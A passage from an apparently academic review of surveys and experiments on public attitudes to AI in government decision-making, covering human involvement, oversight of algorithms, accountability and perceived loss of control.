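In 2023, about two-thirds of answers favored a human making the decision, with or without AI advice, and a third favored AI making it. Very few people wanted AI to decide alone. The human-only share had grown by more than seven points, well beyond what chance would normally produce with samples of this size. This growth mostly reflected a fall in support for AI decisions that a human checks, while support for AI assistance hardly changed.

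Answers varied widely between the decisions. In 2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in the most serious ones, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a patient's therapy, and only about 3% would let AI end therapy without human oversight. Of the seven decisions, only the release of prisoners is clearly one for the state, so the Swiss figures are better evidence of how people think about serious decisions than of how they think about government offices.

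The BCG survey asked about government services in 2026, and its headline finding is that 65% of respondents want a human involved. Carrasco and colleagues got this figure by adding those who want humans to handle every service with AI support to those who would leave simple services entirely to AI and keep humans for complex ones. The second answer was the most popular in every region. Another 22% would let AI handle both simple and complex services.

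The middle group wants both AI and humans, so it can be counted as supporting either. In the Middle East and Africa, the report describes 78% of people as open to direct AI involvement, including 45% who want humans to handle complex services. Adding that 45% to the 16% who want humans to handle everything with AI support gives 61% who want a human involved. The 65% also leaves out people who want no AI tools at all, who made up 4% of respondents in the Middle East and Africa and 13% in Europe. When they are counted, roughly three-quarters of BCG's respondents wanted humans to handle at least the complex services.

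People want humans involved in decisions partly so that someone can answer for them. In late 2024, NatCen, a British research organisation, questioned a panel it had recruited through random-sample surveys. It found that 31% preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and that this preference increased with age. Many respondents thought that people "as well as machines" should have to answer for what AI helps to decide, above all in justice and welfare, so at least some people accept the idea of holding a machine accountable.

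BCG also asked respondents which two of six safeguards were most important for increasing their trust. About a third chose an appeal with human review, and similar shares chose public reporting on performance and regular independent audits. Each safeguard would have received 33% if everyone had chosen at random, so the survey offers little evidence that people feel strongly about any of these three. This weakens Carrasco and colleagues' conclusion that people favour accountability they can see. Technical documentation came last, with 23%, which suggests that documents written for specialists would reassure fewer people, as we would expect from Danaher's argument about understanding.

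Some people want a say before a public agency introduces AI. In Nesta's British poll, 52% leaned towards requiring a public consultation first, while 20% thought experts were better equipped to decide. Three-quarters said consultation was at least important for pensions and benefits. This is a wish for input legitimacy, and it does not fit well with the idea that most people would happily leave such decisions to experts. However, supporting consultation in a poll takes little effort, and many of those who want one may never take part.

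### Opinion since 2023

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the two Swiss surveys, and Baumann and colleagues associate the fall in acceptance with the boom that followed. Two surveys cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that happened in the 17 months between them. The figures are also more than three years old, and many more people have used AI since. In the second Swiss survey, only 15% used ChatGPT regularly. In BCG's 2026 survey, 64% used AI tools at least once a week, although BCG surveyed regular internet users, which would raise that number.

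Later surveys do not repeat the Swiss questions, and their results are mixed. The MJ, a British magazine for local government, cites a survey in which 59% of respondents were concerned about AI assessing welfare eligibility, up from 44% two years earlier. BCG found that support for using AI in basic transactions rose by five points between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, the share of its respondents who thought AI's benefits exceeded its risks barely changed overall, but it rose by five points in the Americas and fell from 59% to 50% in the Middle East and Africa.

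These findings could be compatible. People may be getting used to AI that renews licences while becoming more worried about AI that makes decisions affecting whether they can pay the rent. If so, answers to a single question about "AI in government" would combine two opposite trends and might show no change.

Swiss opinion shows how much answers depend on the question. The Swiss turned against AI decisions between 2022 and 2023, but in the 2025 OECD survey they were among the most positive about how their government would use AI. In the same survey, 60% of them expected the government to regulate new technologies appropriately, compared with 42% across the OECD. Swiss opinion may have recovered between the surveys, but people who want only humans to make serious decisions can also be confident that the Swiss government will ensure this.

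### Who is more willing

Attitudes differ most consistently by education. The OECD found that 42% of people with less formal education were not confident about any of its six expectations, compared with 28% of the highly educated. More educated people were also more favourable to AI in the 2019–20 surveys, in Switzerland in 2023, and in the UK and Japan. Women tended to be more doubtful than men, although in Switzerland the gap was clear only for medical decisions.

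Findings on age are less consistent. In 2019 and 2020, older people accepted more of the reasons for algorithmic government. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 41% of people aged 50 and over were not confident about anything, compared with 24% of those under 30. Older people were also less supportive in the UK and Japan. The pattern may have changed once people associated AI with chatbots, which younger people took up more readily. Another possibility is that older people care more about fraud and waste, and so found more to agree with in the earlier questions.

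In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, compared with an average of 35%. If the unease came mainly from Zarsky's privileged majority, those who felt they might face discrimination should be more hopeful about AI than others.

The surveys also link trust in government with more favourable views of its use of AI, which counts against the idea that people who distrust politicians will welcome software as an honest replacement. In the UK, Pickering and colleagues found that people with the most trust in government scored about 0.8 points higher than those with the least on a five-point scale of support for AI in routine tasks, after adjusting for age, education and political views. About half of that gap remained when they also adjusted for attitudes to AI itself. Sidhu and colleagues found that people with anti-elite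 attitudes accepted fewer of the fairness reasons, even though these included keeping officials' biases out of decisions. The OECD found that people who trust their government expect more from its use of AI.

However, all of these questions concern AI that the government chooses and runs. A person who thinks ministers are corrupt has little reason to trust the software they buy, but might still prefer AI to the ministers themselves.

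## Surveys on AI in place of politicians and citizens

Since 2019, several pollsters have asked whether people would prefer AI to their politicians, and some results appear to show strong demand for rule by AI.

### Polls that seem to show demand for rule by AI

The best-known polls come from IE University in Spain, which surveys Europeans about technology every year. In its 2019 survey of eight western European countries, one in four people said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The share was one in three in the Netherlands, Germany and the UK. Diego Rubio, who ran the IE research centre responsible for the survey, said in *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* that this probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Yet 70% of respondents also wanted politicians to curb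 automation, even if that slowed technological progress.

For *European Tech Insights 2021*, IE University asked 2,769 adults in 11 countries in January 2021 how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Across the nine European countries, 51% were in favour, as were 75% in China, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons were against.

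Most of the European support was mild, with 16% strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour. Respondents could not answer "don't know", so people who had never thought about it had to lean one way or the other. They were also considering giving an algorithm only some of the seats in parliament, a more modest proposal than the title of IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

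With about 250 respondents per country, each national figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. The respondents also came from volunteer online panels and matched the population only on age and sex. Support was clearly above half in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%) and clearly below half in the UK. In the other six European countries, it was too close to half to show whether a majority was in favour. The same is true of Europe as a whole, where support was 51% among more than 2,200 respondents, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

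The British, Germans and Dutch were more supportive of AI than average in 2019, but in 2021 they were the three least supportive. British support was about a third both times, while the European average doubled. The new question is a more likely explanation than opinion in countries like Spain and Italy changing that much in two years.

People could use the new question to express a low opinion of politicians. Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers on the 2021 survey, told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Washington, that belief in democracy had been declining for decades and that few people know their MP or what their MP does. Europeans in the survey put ending corruption first among the things that would improve people's belief in democracy. More recently, people in 25 countries gave their elected officials fairly negative ratings in Pew Research Center's *Views of elected officials*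 (2025). Reducing the number of politicians can also be popular when AI isn't involved. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved a cut in the size of their parliament. Someone who wanted fewer politicians could have supported IE University's proposal without caring much about the algorithm.

Another result from 2021 supports this explanation. Only about a third of Europeans would rather have AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments, although they were told that AI is often more accurate than humans. In Spain, 66% supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but only 41% preferred AI for welfare decisions. If respondents just liked being governed by AI, these figures should be closer. However, the welfare question asked about replacing the human completely, so dislike of politicians may not explain the whole difference. Protest also seems a weaker explanation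 for the result in China, where citizens do not directly elect the national parliament and would lose less of a say by giving seats to an algorithm.

IE University did not repeat the question in its 2024 or 2025 survey, so we cannot tell from its surveys whether support has since changed. Its *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) instead asked 3,006 people in ten countries about replacing voters. Respondents imagined an app that used their political opinions to suggest candidates, and 21.2% said they would trust it to vote for them. The share was 34.8% among those aged 18 to 24 and 8.8% among those aged 65 and over. IE University excluded "don't know" answers from its percentages, so these figures may be slightly too high.

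For some government decisions, the 2024 survey also let respondents choose AI with human supervision. For deciding who gets welfare and how much, 46.2% wanted AI with some human supervision, 12.4% wanted full automation, and 41.4% opposed using AI. For parole decisions, 64% opposed using AI even with supervision.

### AI that decides and AI that helps people decide

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which collects public views on AI for governments and AI companies, got very different results in 2026. In its regular Global Dialogues, people answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. CIP's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, with participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

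The Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions. 3.7% chose having an AI decide on their behalf, and 8.4% chose having a human do so. Meanwhile, 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves after an AI helped them understand the issues, and the remaining 38% preferred something else. Few people wanted to delegate the decision to anyone, so the low support for having an AI decide partly reflects a general dislike of delegation.

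Like the support for consultation in Nesta's British poll, this counts against the argument in *Stealth Democracy*, though here too such answers take little effort to give. Nearly half the participants (48.7%) said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. Most (77.2%) said they would be more likely to participate if an AI gave them a personal report on what a community decision would mean for their household.

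Participants were also reluctant to let AI stand in for them. While 30.6% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with AI representing those arguments, only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. Only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by an AI.

A third of participants (33.0%) would rather have an AI apply existing rules to reach a quick answer than hold a longer meeting in person. CIP, which describes people as rejecting "surrender" to AI and wanting "empowerment" by it, presents this as a preference for AI assistance. But if the AI's answer settles the matter, the AI is governing, even if humans wrote the rules. Far more than 3.7% of participants therefore seem willing to let AI make some kinds of decision, at least when the alternative is a long meeting.

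CIP does not present the Global Dialogues as a representative poll. All participants had reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and they tended to live in cities and use digital technology a lot. The sample covered 69 countries with an average of 16 people each, far too few to draw conclusions about national opinion.

Pew Research Center (2025) has better evidence for the United States, because it recruits its panel members from randomly selected home addresses rather than letting people sign up (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). In June 2025, it asked 2,505 adults how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Sixty percent said none at all, 23% a small role and 4% a big role, while 13% were not sure.

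The same respondents were much more positive about using AI to search for fraud in benefit claims, where 70% wanted it to play at least a small role and only 15% wanted none. Many of the 60% who opposed any role in governing therefore accepted another use of AI in government. It is unclear what they were rejecting, because "a role" in making decisions could mean advising the president or replacing him.

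AI assistance can be unpopular in politics too. In the Pew survey, 71% said they would think less of a candidate if they liked a speech and then learned the candidate had used AI to write it. They might feel deceived about whose words they had heard. In IE University's 2024 survey, only 34.9% of Europeans said they would trust tools such as ChatGPT to summarise parliamentary debates accurately, although such summaries would leave every decision with humans.

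### Why 51% and 3.7% can both be honest results

The two figures come from questions that differ in almost every respect. The table compares them with related results.

| Survey | What people were considering | How they could answer | Support for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, Europe, 2021 | Giving an algorithm some parliamentary seats | Strongly or somewhat for or against | 51% |
| IE University, Europe, 2024 | Trusting an app to vote for them | Yes or no | 21.2% |
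| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries, 2026 | Having AI make community decisions for them | Choose the arrangement they would like most | 3.7% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 69 countries, 2026 | Having AI apply existing rules quickly | Compare it with a longer meeting | 33.0% |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2025 | Giving AI a role in decisions on governing the country | Big role, small role, no role or not sure | 27% (4% for a big role) |

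The most important difference between the surveys is probably the answers they offered. IE University asked whether people were for or against one proposal, so its 51% includes everyone who found the idea tolerable. CIP asked which arrangement people would like most, and 3.7% chose rule by AI over every other option.

The same opinions could produce both results. For example, 51 out of 100 people might accept an algorithm in some parliamentary seats, but 47 of them might prefer that AI explain the issues and let them decide, or that the community use some other arrangement. The remaining 4 would most like AI to decide. Then 51% would say yes if asked whether they accept an algorithm in those seats, and 4% would choose AI deciding if asked for their favourite arrangement.

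The questions also differ in who would lose power. Under IE University's proposal, some politicians would lose their seats, while respondents would keep their votes and gain an algorithm designed to serve their interests. In CIP's question, the participants themselves would give up the decision. People who resent their MPs might support the first idea but oppose the second.

IE University's wording was also unusually favourable to AI. It described an algorithm that would "maximise your interests", without mentioning that the algorithm might fail or that other people's interests might conflict with the respondent's, so respondents who took it literally were approving of something better than any existing politician or AI system.

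The difference in samples probably does not explain the gap. In 2021, more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 were against it. The participants in the Global Dialogues were mostly young and used to technology, so on that pattern they should have been more favourable to rule by AI than the general public. But the surveys were five years apart and covered different countries, and opinion may have changed in that time. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to randomly assign the two questions within one sample, which none of these surveys did.

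### Believing that AI is competent without giving it authority

In CIP's ninth round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted AI to make community decisions for them. At least about nine in ten of those who agreed, then, did not choose to have AI decide for their community. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the two questions concern different decisions and agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing between alternatives.

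The belief that AI could do better than politicians has not spread much in the Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% agreement in the fourth round, in May 2025, close to the 2026 figure. With about 1,000 people in each round, differences this small could be due to chance.

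Three reports describe a figure of 58% from the same project differently. In Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives, but the trust figures don't show this, because some people may trust both equally. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58% as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions than local representatives. The project's own index for 2025 puts that share at 37%, so *Democracy and AI* probably used the trust figure by mistake.

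Trusting a chatbot also involves much less than accepting its authority, because users can ignore its advice and it cannot raise their taxes. While 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, only about 34% trusted AI companies, which would presumably build any system that replaced a politician.

CIP tested the difference between competence and authority more directly by asking people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. IE University asked a similar question in *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), and 90.3% of 3,010 Europeans preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. The survey took place in October 2025, when many respondents would have had some experience of AI.

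These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that people mainly want good outcomes. But respondents may not have believed the premise, since people asked to imagine a flawless AI can still think of chatbots that have given them wrong answers. The phrase "more accurate" may also have as little meaning for a law or a prison sentence as for a welfare budget. Many people may simply want a human boss they can talk to.

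Participants in the Global Dialogues also voted on reasons for keeping decisions with humans. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with a statement that people should decide because "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not affected at all. This argument is about input legitimacy, so it would apply however good the AI became. Taken literally, it would also rule out human judges, who do not serve the sentences they impose. People who agree with it may mean that a judge lives under the same laws and could one day be on trial, or that a judge knows what it is like to lose one's freedom.

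In 2025, 28% of participants in the Global Dialogues thought an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when it calculates that doing so would give a better result. American opinion may be becoming less firm. When Pew asked whether AI would ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them, 63% said no in August 2024 and 54% in June 2025. The share saying yes stayed at 13%, while the share who were not sure rose from 23% to 33%. AI candidates have so far won very few votes in elections.

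## Experiments on how much human involvement matters

Some experiments randomly vary how much of a government decision a human makes, which gives better evidence of how much people care about human involvement than comparing polls does. In most of these experiments, people rate AI that advises humans nearly as highly as humans alone and rate AI that works with little human involvement lower, though the differences are often small.

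### An AI budget for the European Union

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich asked 572 German volunteers to read a short text about how the European Union (EU) divides its annual budget. One group read about the real procedure, in which the European Commission drafts a budget, and national governments and the European Parliament then negotiate over it. A second group read that AI calculated the best division from all available data, and that the same institutions debated the result and could change it. A third group read that AI made the same calculation, the EU's Court of Auditors checked it, and two members of the Commission signed it. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the procedure differed.

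Respondents then rated the procedure and its results from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| What respondents rated | Politicians alone | AI proposes, politicians debate | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say (input legitimacy) | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| The process was fair and appropriate (throughput legitimacy) | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| The process would achieve the EU's goals (output legitimacy) | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
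| They accepted the decision (output legitimacy) | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

AI alone scored lowest on every measure. Starke and Lünich had expected it to beat the politicians on results, because people often see algorithms as objective. Replacing politicians with AI lowered scores most on having a say (r = 0.25). An r of 0 means no difference, and researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. The effect was 0.15 for both fairness and acceptance of the decision, and 0.11 for achieving the EU's goals.

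People rated the procedure in which politicians debated the AI's proposal clearly lower than politicians alone only on having a say (r = 0.13). The other differences could easily be chance. People may still have seen the two procedures differently, because with about 185 people in each group, the fairness ratings are also consistent with a real gap of nearly 0.3 points.

The third arrangement was not quite "AI alone", since auditors checked the budget and two commissioners signed it. Respondents saw some role for politicians in it, rating that role 2.63 out of 5, compared with 3.41 when politicians debated the AI's proposal and 4.45 when politicians did everything. The check and signatures therefore added much less legitimacy than a debate did. Respondents may have valued the power to change the budget, or they may have wanted more elected politicians involved. The experiment varied both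 together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

The volunteers were also unusually well educated (59% had a degree or similar qualification), and the text did not specify what the AI would optimise. A person could reasonably doubt that there is an optimal split between farm subsidies and research. Politicians alone scored only 1.90 for giving citizens a say, so AI mostly reduced an influence that respondents already thought was very small.

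### Wind turbines and a citizens' council

A later German experiment used a more specific decision and a better sample. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) surveyed 1,205 people in July and August 2022 about how a region should choose sites for wind turbines. The sample matched the population on age, gender and education. Half the respondents read that AI would propose sites using technical, geographical and local acceptance data, and the other half read that a citizens' council would propose them. In both versions, the regional authority had to approve the sites.

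On a five-point scale, the citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher on giving people a say. The two procedures differed by 0.06 points or less on fairness, achieving the policy's goals and acceptance of the decision. The sample was large enough that a real fairness gap of much more than 0.1 points in either direction would be hard to reconcile with the data.

The council may have scored higher than AI on giving residents a say largely because it invites them to discuss the sites in person, which ordinary planning offices rarely do. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two whole procedures, and that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared AI with an ordinary planning office. The council's advantage on having a say did not make people see the process as fairer.

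The experiment also tested whether a security threat makes people more willing to accept AI. Half of each group read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, describing energy as a weapon. The quotation could have made people keener on anything that speeds up decisions, or more insistent that a human answer for them. It had no detectable effect on any of the ratings, with or without AI. But Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and people were already worried about gas supplies. Even those who did not see the quotation rated the security threat as playing a moderate role in the decision, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a new emergency.

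Respondents' views on wind power predicted their acceptance of the decision far better than the procedure did. The standardised coefficients, which put both on a common scale, were 0.63 and 0.02. The first figure is only a correlation, because the experiment did not randomly assign people's views on wind power. Still, a government that wants people to accept a wind farm would probably gain more by persuading them to support wind farms than by changing who draws up the list of sites.

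These results look surprisingly favourable to AI compared with a representative German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. The survey asked about AI in politics generally, whereas people in the experiment knew what the AI would do and who had to approve its work.

### How much weight to give AI

People who accept AI as an adviser may still disagree about how much its advice should count. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) examined this in three studies of UK respondents. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to inform and advise these groups. They also thought AI was more suitable for less ideologically charged decisions.

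Respondents also thought that AI, like human experts, does more to produce good results than to make the process fair or give people a say. In the EU budget ratings, AI alone likewise scored higher for achieving the EU's goals (3.18) than for giving citizens a say (1.45). But politicians also scored higher for results than for giving citizens a say, so this may reflect people's opinions of distant government as much as their opinions of AI.

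A given weight is hard to translate into practice. If software writes the only draft and politicians change a few lines, the politicians formally have all the authority, but the software has determined most of the outcome. A respondent who wants AI to have a minor role might object to that or be satisfied because humans voted on the draft.

### Human involvement compared with accuracy and cost

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with a British online panel of 2,143 people in December 2019. Respondents chose between two systems at a time for processing permit applications. The systems varied in human involvement, with an algorithm making 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the decision. They also varied in accuracy, cost, openness and the right to appeal.

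All participants judged systems for work visas. Half then judged systems for parking permits that depended on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion. The others judged systems for parking permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered a system's chance of being chosen.

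| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

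People cared about human involvement, but accuracy, cost and appeals mattered much more. The effect of human involvement is statistically clear only for visas. The 3-point effect for the first kind of parking permit is significant only at the 10% level, and the 1-point effect for the other kind is indistinguishable from zero.

Where officials had a lot of discretion, people slightly preferred a human share of 25% to none, and showed no clear preference for a larger one. Horvath and colleagues conclude that people wanted to cap human involvement in such cases, which would make sense if applicants feared that officials would favour their friends. But this result, too, passes only the lenient test. Horvath and colleagues made nine comparisons, testing three human shares for each of three kinds of permit, so about one should pass by chance.

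The design probably understates how much people value human involvement. Every system used AI, so nobody could choose a fully human process. The description of a system with no human share still began with "an administrator processes the application", which may have reassured people that a person was involved. Also, few people can picture what it means for a computer to make 75% of a decision about a parking space.

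The effects in a conjoint experiment also depend on how far researchers move each feature. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time makes twenty times as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time, so respondents' strong reaction is unsurprising. But even a smaller increase in accuracy, from 80% to 90%, made a visa system 8 points more popular, twice the effect of raising the human share from zero to 75%.

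Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to make up for a system's other faults, but found little sign of this. People were no more forgiving of an inaccurate algorithm when an official made more of the decision. The clearest exception concerned cost. For parking permits that involved little discretion, a £100 fee put people off less when a human made most of the decision, perhaps because they felt that a person's time was worth paying for.

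Respondents also rated how fair each system was. Accuracy and appeals made systems seem fairer, while how much of the decision a human made had almost no effect. This fits the algocracy argument less well than the theory that people mainly want good results. Openness about the algorithm also mattered less than Danaher would expect. The appeal result fits the principal-agent theory, because it suggests that people care more about being able to correct a wrong decision than about how much of each decision a human makes.

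Although the averages don't show it, human involvement did matter to people who preferred dealing with officials in person or by phone to using an app. Their support for visa systems rose from 47% when there was no human share to 54% when the human share was 75%. Among people who preferred apps, the size of the human share made little difference to which systems they chose.

### Child protection in Finland

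*AI in the Public Eye* and *Algorithmic governance* (2025) describe Finnish experiments on child protection, where a wrong decision can do serious harm. In the experiments, software would assess what a family needs. The researchers randomly varied whether the agency was open about the algorithm and whether a human had discretion over the decision. The participants were 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens.

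Human discretion and openness about the algorithm each increased perceived legitimacy in both groups, and the effects were larger among the administrators. This was partly unexpected, because *AI in the Public Eye* had predicted, before the citizens were surveyed, that the public would value openness more than civil servants did.

Administrators may care more about discretion because they know what it is like to defend a decision. They may also have read the descriptions more carefully, which would make any difference between versions look larger. In either case, officials who choose safeguards that would reassure them could overestimate how much those safeguards will reassure everyone else.

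Believing that a process is fair also may not change what people do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues. More detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

Giving people discretion does not guarantee good decisions either. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams could consult an algorithm's risk score when deciding which families to investigate. It notes that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Agencies cannot visit every family, so people deciding without software also leave some children in danger.

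### Few experiments cover more than one country

Almost all of these experiments covered only one European country each. The German experiments and the British one on permits predate ChatGPT, and Swiss opinion turned against AI decisions after its release. The results may therefore not hold in the same countries today, and they provide very little evidence about places where people have more reason to fear officials.

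One large experiment covered eight European countries but did not vary how much humans were involved in the decision. In the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, researchers asked more than 11,000 people whether they would expect discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. Some people first considered AI making the decision, and others first considered human recruiters.

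People worried more about discrimination by humans if they had thought about AI first, and less about discrimination by AI if they had thought about human recruiters first. So people's opinions of each depend partly on whether they have the other in mind. In the two German experiments, each person read about only one arrangement. Reminding them that politicians or officials can be biased might have improved their ratings of AI, even if its role stayed the same.

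### Whether the human checks anything

Researchers tell participants in an experiment that an official reviews the software's work, but an official in a real benefits office might have only a few minutes for each file and see only a recommendation to refuse the claim.

People can find human involvement reassuring without knowing whether it will catch mistakes. *Exploring citizens stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people who saw a prototype of an AI-enabled welfare service in Norway. They were generally positive, partly because they trusted the government and partly because human involvement reassured them. The service did not yet exist, so they could not have known whether the humans involved would catch mistakes. Their reassurance therefore did not depend on accountability in Bovens's sense.

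In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies create a false sense of security. He also concluded that they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a bad system by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

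The experiments on legitimacy suggest that adding a human makes people more willing to accept a system. If Green is right, the human doesn't make the system's decisions much better, so a government could add one to win approval for software that people would otherwise rightly reject.

The evidence on deference is less one-sided than this suggests. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people misuse an algorithm's advice through automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) or selective adherence (following advice mainly when it matches their stereotypes about a group). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with citizens acting as decision-makers (605 and 904 participants) and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

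Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave equivalent advice. This counts against the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines. It does not show that they review algorithmic advice well, because they could be equally likely to accept mistaken advice from either source.

Citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. A reviewer with this habit could make a system less fair by overruling harsh recommendations for some groups and approving them for others. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to bias. That is plausible, but civil servants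 differ from other citizens in many ways, and the researchers could not randomly assign exposure to the scandal.

If the scandal did make civil servants more careful, the quality of oversight depends partly on conditions that an agency can change, which is the main reply to Green. A reviewer with enough time, the relevant information and the authority to overrule the software can be a real check, even if a hurried reviewer is not. The British data protection regulator takes a similar view in its draft guidance. The same issue arises with laws that require human oversight.

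Green and the defenders of oversight agree that a human signature has no value by itself, but they differ over the burden of proof. The defenders list the conditions that would make oversight work, while Green wants evidence that it does work before an agency relies on it. His demand seems reasonable, because a review can look thorough and achieve almost nothing.

Suppose that software gets 5% of benefit claims wrong. Reviewers catch a fifth of these mistakes, but they also wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions. The share of claims with a wrong result is then

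0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495,

or 4.95%, hardly better than the software alone. If the reviewers caught four-fifths of the mistakes, the share would fall to 1.95%. A count of how often reviewers overrule the software would not reveal whether they were helping, because it mixes good reversals with bad ones. An agency could find out by slipping files with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

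A reviewer who catches few errors might still provide some accountability, because a parent or a court can question them. But the public may hold the agency responsible even without a reviewer. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, respondents did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did.

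In the EU budget experiment, two commissioners' signatures did little to win respondents over, which suggests that people do not treat all human involvement as equal. But respondents in that experiment, and in those on wind turbines and permits, did not learn how much time the humans had or how often they changed the result. Researchers could tell one group that officials examine each file for half an hour and another that they take ten seconds. If both groups found the system equally legitimate, the official's presence would mainly serve to reassure people.

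## Experiments on loss of control and on who must answer

Most of the experiments on human involvement asked people to judge a decision procedure. In a UK experiment published in May 2025, Wuttke and colleagues instead measured what people thought of their government after they read about its use of AI. Reading praise of AI's efficiency raised people's trust in government but also made them feel they had less control.

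### Efficient AI raised trust and lowered perceived control

Wuttke and colleagues surveyed 1,201 people through Prolific, in a sample that resembled the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of government work: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. Each description had five versions, and chance determined which one a person saw. In the first version, humans do the work, with delays and inconsistencies. In the second, AI makes it faster and more consistent. The other three versions repeat the praise of AI and add a problem:

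- **Dependency:** the staff who remain can hardly check the AI's decisions, and human expertise has withered.
- **Contestability:** people who object to a decision struggle to get a human to look at their case.
- **Assessability:** the developer keeps the system's workings secret, so nobody can check it for bias.

After each description, respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. Two statements measured trust in the government, one to act in its citizens' best interests and the other "to make quick and good decisions". Two others measured loss of control, one stating that the country is losing control over important government decisions and the other that decisions affecting the respondent's life "are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

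Respondents who read about human officials averaged 3.21 for trust and 4.14 for loss of control. The table shows how much the averages for the other versions differed from these.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | −0.45 | +1.22 |
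| AI with benefits and poor assessability | −0.55 | +1.29 |

The trust and control results in the first row are more compatible than they look. One of the trust statements mentions quick decisions, and respondents had just read that AI speeds things up. The control statements are about who decides, and software that processes everybody's tax return could easily seem like an anonymous force. A taxpayer can expect her refund sooner and still feel that she has less influence over the tax office. Efficient AI seems to have increased the government's output legitimacy but somewhat reduced its input legitimacy.

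A pre-test with 301 other people suggests another reason why praise of AI made people feel less in control. Those who read only about AI's benefits agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without it, even though nobody had told them that the government depended on AI. Their agreement was 0.8 points higher than that of people who read about officials.

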